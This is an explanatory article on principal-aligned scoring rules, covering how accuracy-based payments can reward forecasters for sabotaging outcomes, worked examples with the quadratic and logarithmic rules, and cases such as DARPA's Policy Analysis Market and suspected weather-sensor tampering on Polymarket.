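# Principal-aligned scoring rules: paying forecasters without rewarding outcomes the designer dislikes

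## How paying for accurate forecasts can pay for sabotage

A scoring rule is a formula for paying a forecaster based on the probability he gave each possible outcome and on which outcome occurred. Statisticians and meteorologists have studied such rules since the 1950s, mostly as a way to get honest probabilities from people who know more than whoever is paying them. Principal-aligned scoring rules are meant for cases where the forecaster can affect the event and the party paying him cares how it turns out.

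Suppose a company wants to know whether its new product will launch on time. A manager asks an engineer on the project for a probability and offers him a bonus that grows with the forecast's accuracy. The engineer is a good person to ask because he sees the state of the work every day. But he can also delay the launch, by leaving a bug for someone else to find or holding up a review for a week. If he already thinks the launch will probably slip, the bonus rewards him for making sure that it does, because the delay makes his forecast more accurate.

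Shi, Conitzer and Guo founded the subject with *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), which gives this example and another, a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen. They called a mechanism that avoids the problem "principal-aligned". In economics, the principal is the party who sets the terms and pays.

### What a proper rule pays

The designer, here the manager, sets the payment rule and has preferences over what happens. The outcomes are the possible results, exactly one of which occurs. In this example they are "on time" and "late". The forecaster's belief p is the probability he assigns to an on-time launch, and his report r is the probability he states. A scoring rule S(r, i) sets the payment for report r when outcome i occurs.

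A scoring rule is proper if reporting his true belief gives the forecaster at least as high an expected payment as any other report, and strictly proper if every other report gives him a lower one. The expected payment is the average he calculates using his own probabilities, so the definition suits a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares only about his average payment. Border points out in his lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* that a flat fee is proper, since it gives the forecaster no reason to lie. Designers want strict properness because it also gives him a reason to be honest.

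The quadratic rule is a standard strictly proper rule. If r is the reported probability of an on-time launch, it pays 1 − (1 − r)² when the launch is on time and 1 − r² when it is late, so the penalty grows with the square of the forecaster's error. Weather forecasters know this squared error as the Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Brier. The rule subtracts it from 1 to keep payments from going negative. For any number of outcomes, the rule is S(r, i) = 1/2 + r_i − (1/2)Σr_j², where r_i is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

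An engineer who believes p and reports r expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p + p² − (p − r)².

Only the last term depends on his report, and it vanishes when r = p. Honesty is therefore the unique best report, and a lie costs him exactly the square of its size. For an engineer who believes 0.3 the choices look like this:

| Report r | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Expected payment at p = 0.3 |
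|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

An honest forecaster with belief p expects to earn G(p), the expected payment function. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p + p², so G(0.3) = 0.79, the value in the table.

### Why the curve bends upward

G is convex for every proper rule, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Once the engineer fixes his report, his expected payment is a straight line when plotted against his belief p. Under the quadratic rule, the line for a report of 0.3 falls from 0.91 at p = 0, where lateness is certain, to 0.51 at p = 1, and the line for 0.5 is flat at 0.75. Under any proper rule, an honest report puts the forecaster on the highest line at his own belief. G is therefore the upper edge of all these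 lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upward. For the quadratic rule, G is a shallow bowl, with a height of 1 at both ends and 0.75 at the bottom.

The construction also works in reverse, so any convex curve gives a proper scoring rule. The payments for "late" and "on time" are the heights, at the left and right edges, of the line that touches the curve at r without crossing it. At 0.3 the bowl is 0.79 high and its slope is −0.4, so the line reaches 0.91 on the left and 0.51 on the right, as in the table. According to Border, the computer scientist John McCarthy stated a result like this in 1956 without a proof. Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971) later generalized it using convex analysis. Choosing a proper scoring rule amounts to choosing a convex curve, and the forecaster's incentives depend on where that curve rises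 and falls.

The bend in G rewards a forecaster for finding things out. Suppose the engineer thinks the launch has a 0.5 chance of success, so his expected payment is 0.75. Before he reports, he can read test results that will move his belief to either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. G is 0.84 at both beliefs, so reading the results raises his expected payment by 0.09, and he will read them if doing so costs him less than that. The designer presumably wants this. But a forecaster can also raise his expected payment without learning anything.

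### From 0.79 to 1

The engineer in the earlier example believes the probability of an on-time launch is 0.3. If he leaves the launch alone and reports honestly, his expected payment is 0.79. If he makes lateness certain, his belief drops to 0, he honestly reports 0, and he receives 1. Causing the delay raises his expected payment by 0.21 without requiring him to lie. With payments in units of $10,000, he gains $2,100 from a delay that may cost the company far more.

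The engineer can gain from sabotage even without full control over the launch. If he can only lower the chance of an on-time launch from 0.3 to 0.2, his expected payment still rises from 0.79 to 0.84. The gain also depends on when he can act. If he has already reported 0.3 when he gets the chance to cause a delay, causing it earns him 0.91, which is 0.12 more than his expected payment without it.

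An optimistic engineer at p = 0.7 also expects 0.79, because the expected-payment curve is symmetric around 0.5, but a small push toward lateness, to p = 0.6, would lower that to 0.76. He gains from such a push only if it takes p below 0.3. Certain lateness and a certain on-time launch both pay 1, so what he does may depend on which is easier to bring about, and it is usually easier to delay a launch than to keep it on schedule.

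Border notes that a proper rule stays proper when the designer multiplies every payment by the same positive number or adds the same constant to all of them, so she can pay less and keep the rule proper. Halving the quadratic rule halves the reward for sabotage, to 0.105, but it also halves the reward for reading the test results, to 0.045. Reducing the scale further brings the rule closer to a flat fee, which rewards neither. The designer has to change the shape of the curve rather than its scale, so that it never rises in the direction she dislikes, which is roughly what principal alignment requires.

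The designer also can't reliably identify a saboteur from the scores, because an engineer with perfect foresight would collect 1 every time, just as a saboteur would. Over many launches, the designer might notice that about three in ten are on time with the foresighted engineer and none are with the saboteur, but a company launching one product can't make that comparison.

### What properness takes for granted

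The proof that the quadratic rule is proper still holds. Properness compares reports while holding the probabilities of the outcomes fixed. It doesn't cover what the forecaster would gain by changing those probabilities, because the theory assumed from early on that he could not. McCarthy's 1956 paper assumes that neither the forecaster nor the party paying him "can influence the predicted event". Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this line in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and drop the assumption, which they say most later work on scoring rules has kept.

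In McCarthy's own example, it was safe to assume that the forecaster could not affect the outcome. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a client who paid a weatherman according to the probabilities the weatherman stated and the weather that followed. The weatherman could spend money on experiments to improve his forecast, but he could not make it rain. McCarthy then discussed a contractor who runs a business for its owner and does control the result. He conjectured that the only way to motivate such a contractor fully is to sell him the business, so that he bears the whole gain or loss, but admitted that he had no precise theorem.

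Sabotage is easy to confuse with other ways of gaming a forecast, such as misreporting. An engineer who believes 0.3, reports 0 and leaves the launch alone expects to be paid 0.70, which is 0.09 less than he would expect from an honest report. A strictly proper rule is therefore enough to discourage misreporting. The saboteur avoids this penalty because his report is true by the time he makes it.

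Manipulating a market price is different from sabotage. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event occurs, and the price serves as a rough probability. A trader may push the price away from the probability he believes in order to mislead other traders, profit in a second market that follows the first, or sway a decision based on the price. For example, an engineer might overpay for "on time" contracts, hoping that management will see the price and keep his project alive. He expects to lose money on the contracts and make it back elsewhere, whereas a saboteur profits from the forecast itself.

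Boeken and colleagues are mainly concerned with another possibility, that publishing a forecast changes the event. One of their examples is a prediction of heavy traffic that sends drivers onto other roads. The engineer instead influences the event through what he does at work, and he could do so even if only the payroll office saw his forecast.

### Terrorism futures and a thermometer in Paris

The worry became public in 2003 over the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been developing since May 2001. It was to be an exchange where traders would buy and sell contracts on political developments in the Middle East. On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it at a press conference. The project's website had shown sample screens faintly behind its text, and the sample items included the assassination of Yasser Arafat, a North Korean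 missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden called the plan "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". Within a day the Pentagon announced that it was cancelling the project, and by the end of the week John Poindexter, who ran the responsible office at DARPA, had offered to resign.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work had helped inspire the project, disputed that it was a terrorism market. The senators objected partly out of moral disgust, which no payment formula would address. They also feared that someone able to bring about an attack could profit by betting on it first. The market never opened, so there is no evidence from this case on whether anyone would have tried.

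Companies that run prediction markets among their own staff face a milder and probably more common version of this problem. The people building a product know most about its launch, and any of them can slow it down. An employee holding contracts that pay if the launch is late only has to work a little less hard, which need not be as deliberate as sabotage. Some colleagues with just as much influence over the date may not be trading at all.

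NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a recent case of suspected sabotage involving Polymarket, a large online prediction market. An anonymous trader bet $119 that the top temperature in Paris on April 15 would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit. The sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which Polymarket used to settle the bet, logged a sudden spike, and the trader made a profit of $21,398. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, and the trader deleted the account. Users of online forums guessed that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer.

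The French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint alleging tampering with the automated system that takes the readings. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in the CNN story *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that bettors had won on unexpected spikes on two occasions that month. Police were still investigating the suspected tampering in late April.

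If the suspicion is right, someone changed the recorded temperature by heating the sensor. Payment depends on the official record, so a forecaster who can alter the record can change the outcome. On a contract that pays one dollar, a stake of $119 and a profit of $21,398 imply an average price of a little over half a cent, or a chance of about 0.6 percent. Under the quadratic rule, a lone forecaster who honestly gave the spike that chance would already expect to earn 0.994, and causing the spike would earn him only 0.006 more. In a market, where a trader earns money by being right when the current price is wrong, causing it would earn him about 180 times his stake. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget, but a bettor who can get near that one has the same reason to heat it.

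## Which payment rules never reward a worse outcome

The manager needs a rule under which the engineer's expected payment never rises when the manager's prospects get worse. To write down such a rule, she first gives each outcome i a utility u_i, with larger numbers for outcomes she likes better. If the outcome probabilities are p, her expected utility is u·p, the sum of each u_i times its p_i. With a utility of 1 for an on-time launch and 0 for a late one, her expected utility is the chance of launching on time.

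Suppose the forecaster can change the probabilities from any p to any p′. A proper rule is principal-aligned for him if, for every such pair,

u·p′ ≤ u·p implies G(p′) ≤ G(p).

Under a principal-aligned rule, an engineer can't raise his expected payment by changing the odds of a launch's outcomes unless the change also leaves his manager better off. The rule guards against every possible change, though no real engineer has that much power over a launch. This makes it safe for a manager who doesn't know which changes the engineer can make. Once she knows that some are beyond him, she has more rules to choose from.

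Shi and colleagues characterized all the proper rules that are principal-aligned. In their setting, which Chen and Pennock (2010) describe in the survey *Designing Markets for Prediction*, the designer's utilities are given and each forecaster reports only once. A forecaster therefore can't mislead the others early and profit later by correcting their mistakes. The form of the aligned rules follows from the definitions in a few steps and is easiest to see with two outcomes.

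### A bonus for launching on time

The trouble with the quadratic rule is that its curve, G(p) = 1 − p + p², slopes downward from p = 0 to p = 0.5. The manager can tilt the curve with an outcome bonus, an extra payment that depends only on what happens and not on what he reported. If she pays him an extra b for an on-time launch, an engineer with belief p expects to collect bp of it, so

G(p) = 1 − p + p² + bp.

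The slope of this curve is b − 1 + 2p. It is lowest at p = 0, where it equals b − 1, so b = 1 is the smallest bonus that keeps the curve from sloping downward anywhere. With that bonus, G(p) = 1 + p².

The bonus doesn't interfere with honesty. It adds the same bp to his expected payment whatever he reports, so a lie still costs him the square of its size. His reason to read the test results also survives intact: they still raise his expected payment by 0.09. The bonus changes only what he stands to gain or lose by tampering with the launch. For the engineer who starts out believing 0.3, the expected payments are:

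| What he does | Plain quadratic rule | With a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the launch alone and reports 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| Lowers the chance to 0.2 and reports 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Makes lateness certain and reports 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reports 0.3, then makes lateness certain | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Raises the chance to 0.4 and reports 0.4 | 0.76 | 1.16 |

Sabotage pays exactly what it did before. It has stopped being attractive because leaving the launch alone now pays more.

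A smaller bonus fails near p = 0. With a bonus of 0.8, the curve slopes downward below p = 0.1, and an engineer who gives the launch a 10 percent chance expects 0.99 if he leaves it alone and 1 if he kills it. That gain of 0.01 is the most anyone can get from sabotage under this bonus, whereas an engineer at p = 0.5 can gain 0.25 under the plain rule. Setting the bonus slightly too low therefore creates only a small incentive for sabotage, but it affects launches that are already in trouble, whose failure would surprise nobody.

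For any two-outcome rule, the bonus has to cover the largest extra amount that any report could earn from a late launch compared with an on-time one. Under the quadratic rule that amount is 1, because a report of 0 pays 1 if the launch is late and nothing if it is on time. Chen and Pennock explain the subsidy similarly, saying that what the forecaster gets when the desired outcome happens has to exceed whatever he could gain by manipulating the result.

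For some rules this gap has no limit. One is the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. In 2010 Chen and Pennock described the market maker built on it as the de facto standard for prediction markets. They write the rule as a_i + b log(r_i), with a separate constant a_i for each outcome, so the family already includes outcome bonuses. With natural logarithms and b = 1, the slope of the expected payment before any bonus is ln(p/(1 − p)). This falls without limit as p approaches 0, so no bonus can stop the curve from sloping downward there. With a bonus of 1, it slopes downward below p = 0.27, and with a bonus of 10, below about p = 0.00005.

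The manager can still use the logarithmic rule if she refuses extreme reports. Suppose she accepts only reports between 0.01 and 0.99. The largest gap then comes from a report of 0.01, which pays ln 0.99 if the launch is late and ln 0.01 if it is on time. The difference is ln 99, or about 4.6, and a bonus of that size aligns the rule. However, she can no longer tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, since an engineer who believes either will report 0.01. This matters little for a product launch but might matter a lot for a rare disaster.

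The same repair works when the forecast is a date. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a software team in which a worker tells a manager what he knows about a task, the manager predicts how long it will take, and the worker then does it. The worker can't go faster than his best pace, but he can work slowly or hide that he has finished. The paper shows why paying the worker for speed and the manager for accuracy goes wrong. In its example, the worker's score is twice the predicted time minus the actual time, so he prefers a long prediction and may not tell the manager that the task will be quick. The two can also collude, with the manager predicting a late finish and the worker slowing down to match it.

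Their solution gives both people a proper rule for the expected completion time and adds a term that depends only on the actual time, which serves as the outcome bonus. This term must be steep enough that finishing later never raises the worker's score, or the combined score of the two, under any prediction. As with the logarithmic rule, this requires a limit on how steeply the accuracy payment can rise with delay.

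Suppose tasks take at most ten weeks, and a worker predicts six but finishes in four. If his penalty is the squared error, he loses 4 points by reporting that he is done immediately and nothing by holding back the finished work for two weeks. One rule in the family that Bacon and colleagues describe gives the score −20x + 2xy − y², where x is the actual time and y the predicted time, plus any constant needed to keep scores positive. Honest prediction is still optimal, but each week of delay changes the score by 2y − 20, which is never positive when y is at most 10. With a prediction of six weeks, the two-week delay lowers his score by 16 points. Bacon and colleagues note that their result could also be obtained by extending Shi and colleagues' result from a list of separate outcomes to a continuous range.

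### The general form

With two outcomes the manager only had to know which one she preferred, but with three she also has to compare the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose the launch can be on time, a month late or cancelled, and she gives these outcomes utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0. The 1/2 means she is indifferent between a guaranteed month's delay and a coin flip between an on-time launch and a cancellation. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, as they would be on a temperature scale, and only the position of the middle outcome between them carries information.

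If two sets of probabilities, p and p′, give the designer the same expected utility, neither is better for her than the other. The alignment condition then applies in both directions, so G(p) = G(p′). The forecaster's expected payment can therefore depend on the probabilities only through the designer's expected utility, which means G(p) = g(u·p) for some function g of a single number.

The condition also rules out paying more for lower expected utility, so g never decreases. g must also be convex. When a belief puts probability only on her best and worst outcomes, her expected utility rises linearly with the probability of the best one, so the graph of g is a straight slice through the graph of G. G is convex for every proper rule, so the slice is convex too.

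The converse also holds. If g is any convex, nondecreasing function, then g(u·p) is convex in p, because u·p is linear in p, and it satisfies the alignment condition. So the aligned rules for a forecaster who can bring about any shift are exactly the ones that come from a convex, nondecreasing g.

To turn g into payments, the designer uses the same construction as with two outcomes, with a plane in place of a line. For a report r, she takes the plane that touches the surface G at r and pays the height of that plane at whichever outcome occurs. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the general formula along with this picture. Here the surface rises only in the direction of her utility, at a rate of g′(m), where m = u·r is the expected utility implied by the report. The payment works out as

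S(r, i) = g(m) + g′(m)(u_i − m).

The forecaster receives a base amount g(m) that depends on how good a result he predicted. He then gains or loses g′(m) for each unit by which the actual result exceeds or falls short of his prediction. (If g has a kink at m, any slope between those on its two sides works.) With two outcomes, setting g(m) = 1 + m² gives the quadratic rule with its bonus of 1.

Properness also allows the designer to pay less than this formula when an outcome the forecaster called impossible occurs, since an honest forecaster expects this never to happen. But the designer gains nothing by paying less, and if the outcome is a good one, paying less gives the forecaster a reason to prevent it.

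The manager may not mind if the engineer profits from a shift that leaves her expected utility unchanged, so she could rule out only gains from shifts that make her strictly worse off. This weaker condition still requires equal payments whenever her expected utility is equal. Let p and p′ again have the same expected utility, and move p very slightly toward her best outcome. The result is strictly better for her than p′, so it must pay at least as much as p′. A convex function can't suddenly drop as the move shrinks to nothing, so p itself must also pay at least as much as p′. By the same reasoning, p′ must pay at least as much as p, so the two payments are equal. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a result of this kind for an expert who recommends an action that the designer then takes, whenever her expected utility lies strictly between the best and worst possible.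 They also derive payments that rise linearly with her utility, which they interpret as shares in her project.

### What the designer can no longer pay to learn

Under an aligned rule, the designer can pay only for a forecast of one number, her expected utility. A forecaster who is certain of a month's delay and one who gives an on-time launch and a cancellation a 50% chance each both predict an expected utility of 1/2, so an aligned rule must pay them the same on average. The table compares the plain quadratic rule with the aligned rule that has g(m) = 1 + m². Each belief lists the chances of an on-time launch, a month's delay and a cancellation.

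| Belief | Designer's expected utility | Quadratic rule | Aligned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Under the quadratic rule, an engineer who starts at (1/2, 0, 1/2) earns 0.16 more by moving the project to (0, 0.9, 0.1), although the manager is worse off. He replaces a gamble between success and cancellation with an almost certain delay because the delay is easier to forecast.

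No strictly proper rule avoids this problem. A strictly proper rule has a strictly convex G, so the expected payment midway between two beliefs is below the average of the expected payments at those beliefs. The third belief in the table is midway between the first two. Alignment requires the expected payment to be the same at all three, which strict convexity makes impossible.

An outcome bonus can't help here, although it was enough with two outcomes. The manager could choose bonuses that make the first two beliefs pay the same under the quadratic rule, but the third would still pay about 0.19 less than either, because a bonus adds only a linear term to the expected payment and can't remove its curvature. An engineer at the third belief would gain by moving to either of the other two, even if the move slightly harmed the manager. This problem doesn't arise with two outcomes, because the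 chance of an on-time launch is then both the whole forecast and the manager's expected utility.

She can still ask for all three probabilities. The rule remains proper because an honest answer is still among the engineer's best reports. But he loses nothing by giving any other answer with the same expected utility, so he has no financial reason to work out which is right. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove the corresponding result for recommendations. Besides an honest recommendation, the designer can strictly reward only an honest statement of the expected utility of following it. She can't strictly reward an honest statement of, say, the variance of her utility or the probability of a particular outcome.

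This restriction matters most when equally bad outcomes call for different preparations. Suppose a government values no attack at 1 and an attack in either of two cities at 0. It wants to know which city is at risk, but an aligned rule can pay only for a forecast of the total chance of an attack, because paying for the location can reward a forecaster for making an attack more likely. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who puts a 10 percent chance on each city expects to be paid 0.830. If he can ensure that any attack would happen in the first city, he expects 0.840. Even if doing so raised the total chance of an attack from 20 to 21 percent, he would expect 0.834, which is still more than he started with. The government could safely pay for the location only if it knew that its forecasters had no influence over it.

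The quadratic rule can pay a forecaster far more for recommending a worse action. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best available action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under their version of the rule, an honest forecast for the best action earns 1 divided by the number of outcomes, while an honest forecast of the bad outcome earns 1. With ten outcomes, the forecaster earns only 0.1 for recommending the best action, a tenth of the payment for recommending the bad one.

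A designer who acts on a forecaster's advice can get his whole forecast if she knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by at least some amount Δ. Boeken and colleagues describe paying him her realized utility plus a strictly proper score too small to make up for a loss of Δ. The utility payment determines which action he prefers, and the small score rewards him for getting all the probabilities right.

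In the launch example, the manager could pay the engineer her own utility plus one tenth of the quadratic rule. He would then expect 0.575 at (1/2, 0, 1/2) and 0.541 at (0, 0.9, 0.1), so he would leave the project alone. A forecaster who can bring about any shift could still gain by harming her slightly. At (0, 0.99, 0.01) he expects 0.594, and her expected utility is 0.495 instead of 0.5. But he would never do her more than 0.033 of harm, because one tenth of the quadratic rule varies by no more than that from one honest forecast to another. Many managers would probably accept that much harm in return for a full forecast. The drawback is that only a small part of the payment now rewards a careful forecast.

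### Choosing the curve

Within these limits the designer can still choose the shape of g. A constant g is a flat fee. A straight line, g(m) = m, pays the forecaster u_i whatever he reports, so it is an ordinary performance bonus. It gives him a reason to improve the result but no reason to report what he expects. The payment rewards information only where g bends, as was true of G.

With g(m) = m², plus any constant, the curve bends equally everywhere, and a forecaster who misstates the manager's expected utility by some amount loses the square of that amount. The manager may not need precision everywhere. Suppose she only wants to know whether to book advertising, which she should do if her expected utility from the launch is above 0.4. She can let the engineer choose between a fixed payment of 0.4 and a payment equal to her realized utility. He takes the fixed payment when he expects her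 utility to be below 0.4 and the other when he expects it to be above, so she learns from his choice whether to book. Here g is flat at 0.4 until m = 0.4 and then rises, and the rule elicits information only at that kink.

Boutilier comes to a similar conclusion about a different problem, in which the expert cares which decision the designer makes and may shade his forecast to get the one he wants. The scoring function then needs strong curvature only near the beliefs at which her decision would change. In his running example, a mayor is choosing between the park and a rented banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster may be related to the hall's owner. An honest forecast matters a great deal near the chance of rain that would make her switch, but an error far from that point doesn't change where she holds the ceremony.

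### Acting after the report

The forecaster might also wait to act until his report is fixed, as Boutilier describes the experts in the model by Shi and colleagues doing. Under an aligned rule the timing makes no difference. If his report implies an expected utility of m and he later brings about probabilities q, his expected payment is

g(m) + g′(m)(u·q − m).

The slope g′(m) is never negative, so the expected payment can't rise when u·q falls. For the engineer who has reported 0.3 under the repaired quadratic rule, an on-time launch pays 1.51 and a late one pays 0.91. Making the launch late then lowers his expected payment by 0.18, whereas doing so under the plain rule would have raised it by 0.12.

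The payments have to rise in a straight line with the manager's utilities, so the middle outcome's exact utility matters. Matching her ranking of the outcomes isn't enough. Suppose that under some report the rule paid 1 for on time, 0.9 for a month late and nothing for a cancellation, which is the order she prefers. An engineer facing even odds of on time and cancelled would expect 0.5. By making the delay nearly certain, he could expect almost 0.9, even if the manager's expected utility fell slightly. The ranking would be enough if the engineer could only make things later, and never trade a risk of cancellation for a sure delay.

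He might also combine the two by reporting now the result he plans to cause next week, but this gets him nothing extra. If the final probabilities are q, a proper rule pays him at most G(q) on average, which is what an honest forecast of q would earn, and G(q) is highest where the designer's expected utility is highest.

### Aligned but not neutral

A principal-aligned rule can still reward the forecaster for improving the outcome. Under the repaired quadratic rule, the engineer who raises the chance of an on-time launch from 0.3 to 0.4 expects to be paid 0.07 more. A neutral rule would keep his expected payment the same however he changed the probabilities. If the forecaster can bring about any shift, G must then be constant, and only a flat fee makes it so. A designer who wants to pay for any information therefore also has to pay for some movement toward the outcomes she prefers.

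The designer can set a minimum incentive for honest reporting. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in an *Erratum* to their paper, define a rule as providing incentive c if, for any fixed "dummy" report a lazy forecaster might pick, there is some belief for which honesty would earn him at least c more in expectation. A flat fee provides no incentive, while the quadratic rule for two outcomes provides 0.25. The safest dummy report under the quadratic rule is 0.5, which loses 0.25 when the honest report would be 0 or 1.

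Any aligned rule that provides incentive c pays an honest forecaster at least c more when the designer's best outcome is certain than when the worst is certain. To see why, suppose a lazy forecaster always reports that the worst outcome is certain. Under an aligned rule, a better outcome never lowers his payment, so he always gets at least what an honest forecaster gets when the worst outcome is certain. An honest forecaster never expects more than he would get if the best outcome were certain. For honesty to beat laziness by c for some belief, those two payments must differ by at least c. Under the repaired quadratic rule they differ by 1, well above the minimum of 0.25.

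The designer also can't freely choose where this reward is strongest. Because g is convex, its slope never falls as her expected utility rises, so the reward for improving things is weakest when they look bad. Under the repaired quadratic rule, the engineer earns 0.03 for raising the chance of an on-time launch from 0.1 to 0.2, and 0.17 for raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Most managers would prefer to pay more for the first improvement. Raising the bonus above 1 increases the reward for a given improvement by the same amount at every level, which gives the engineer more reason to help a struggling launch but costs the designer more.

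With several forecasters, neutrality is possible in at least one related problem. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* considers a designer who chooses an action using conditional predictions, which are forecasts of what would follow from each option. A forecaster paid for accuracy has an incentive to steer her toward actions with predictable results. Hudson shows that zero-sum competition between forecasters, where one's gain is another's loss, removes their incentive to influence her choice. This result doesn't cover forecasters who can affect the outcome directly, such as an engineer who leaves a bug in the code.

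Alignment also concerns only the payment from the rule, not the effort of fixing a bug. The 0.03 the engineer earns by rescuing a doomed launch may not be worth a lost weekend. Bacon and colleagues assume that salaries and promotions already encourage people to do their best work, so the scoring rule only has to avoid undermining those incentives.

If those other incentives are strong enough, even a rule that isn't aligned may do no damage. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, model two employees who work on a project together while trading in a market on whether it will succeed, with payments from the quadratic rule. When hard work has its own cost or reward within a certain range, both employees report honestly and work exactly as hard as they would without the market. When they are otherwise indifferent to effort, they may slack off and misreport.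 A manager who is confident that her engineer would lose far more than $2,100 by delaying the launch could keep the plain quadratic rule, but she would need to know a good deal about his career prospects to be sure.

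## What changes when the forecaster's possible actions are limited

Under a rule aligned against every possible shift, the manager can't pay for the separate chances of delay and cancellation. However, an engineer may be able to delay a launch but have no say in whether the board cancels it. If the manager knows this, she can drop the conditions that concern cancellation and elicit more of the forecast.

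The shifts in outcome probabilities that a forecaster can bring about are his action set. Each shift has a direction d, a list of changes that sum to zero. With the outcomes in the order on time, late, cancelled, d = (−1, 1, 0) takes probability away from an on-time launch and adds the same amount to a late one. The designer's expected utility then changes at the rate u·d, and the forecaster's expected payment changes at whatever slope G has in that direction. A proper rule is aligned for an action set if, at every belief p and for every direction d in which he can move from p,

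u·d ≤ 0 implies that the slope of G at p along d is at most 0.

The condition has to hold along the whole path, not only at the start. Under the plain quadratic rule, an engineer who gives an on-time launch a probability of 0.7 loses from a small push toward lateness but gains from a large one. Since G is convex, its slope never falls along a straight line, so the designer only has to check the condition at the far end of each line the engineer can move along. If an action is all-or-nothing, such as stopping the launch when he can't make it just slightly riskier, she only has to compare G before and after the action.

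Each shift the forecaster can bring about adds a constraint on the scoring rule, so a rule that is aligned for one set of shifts is also aligned for any subset of them. A weatherman can't affect the rain, so there are no constraints and every proper rule is aligned for him. If a forecaster can bring about any shift, the only aligned rules are those that depend on the designer's expected utility. Shi and colleagues also extended their model to the cases in between. They describe the characterization there as richer, and they found a counterpart to their result on overpaying many forecasters.

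Limits on what the forecaster might believe help in the same way. Bacon and colleagues require their rules to work for a broad range of beliefs about completion times, but note that a company that can exclude many of those beliefs may have more rules to choose from.

### A launch he can delay but not cancel

Suppose the engineer can move probability only between "on time" and "late". The manager uses the quadratic rule with a bonus of 1 for an on-time launch, so

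G(p) = 1/2 + (1/2)(p_1² + p_2² + p_3²) + p_1.

As probability moves from late to on time, p_1 rises, p_2 falls by the same amount and p_3 doesn't change. The slope of G in that direction is p_1 − p_2 + 1, which can't be negative because p_2 is at most 1. The engineer therefore never gains by moving probability the other way, so the rule is aligned for him. Delaying the launch after he reports doesn't help him either, because for a fixed report r he is paid r_1 − r_2 + 1 more for an on-time launch than for a late one, and this difference can't be negative for the same reason.

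The rule is also strictly proper over all three outcomes, which is impossible for a rule aligned against every shift. An engineer who believes (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) but understates the risk of cancellation by reporting (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) expects to lose 0.04 by doing so. The manager can now pay for the detail she had to give up, because the engineer cannot swap a gamble between success and cancellation for a sure delay.

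She could pay a smaller bonus if she knew the risk of cancellation, but that risk is one of the things she is asking about. If she knew it was 0.3, for example, p_2 couldn't exceed 0.7, so a bonus of 0.7 would be enough.

Suppose she was wrong, and the engineer can also get the project cancelled, perhaps by telling a regulator about a flaw he could have fixed. The table gives his expected payment when he starts at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and reports honestly after acting. The last column adds a second bonus, so an on-time launch earns 2 extra and a late one earns 1 extra.

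| What he does | Resulting probabilities | Plain quadratic rule | Bonus of 1 for on time | Bonuses of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the launch alone | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
| Makes any launch late | (0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.49 |
| Makes an on-time launch likelier | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.67 |
| Forces cancellation | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the single bonus, the forecaster earns 0.11 more by cancelling the launch than by leaving it alone. He gains because he can forecast a certain cancellation perfectly and the bonus doesn't pay him less for a cancellation than for a late launch. The proof of alignment was correct, but it covered only the actions on the manager's list.

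The second bonus fixes this by making each outcome worth at least 1 more than the next worse one, which is enough to offset anything the engineer could gain from a more predictable result. If he can only make outcomes worse, the rule is aligned and still strictly proper, and the manager only needs to know how she ranks the outcomes.

More generally, suppose every feasible shift in the outcome probabilities that fails to help the designer lowers her expected utility by at least δ per unit of probability moved. Under the quadratic rule, such a shift can raise the forecaster's expected score by at most 1 per unit. If the designer adds 1/δ times her utility to the payment, the forecaster can't gain from any such shift. With utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 and an engineer who can only make things worse, δ is 1/2, which gives the bonuses of 2 and 1 for the two better outcomes.

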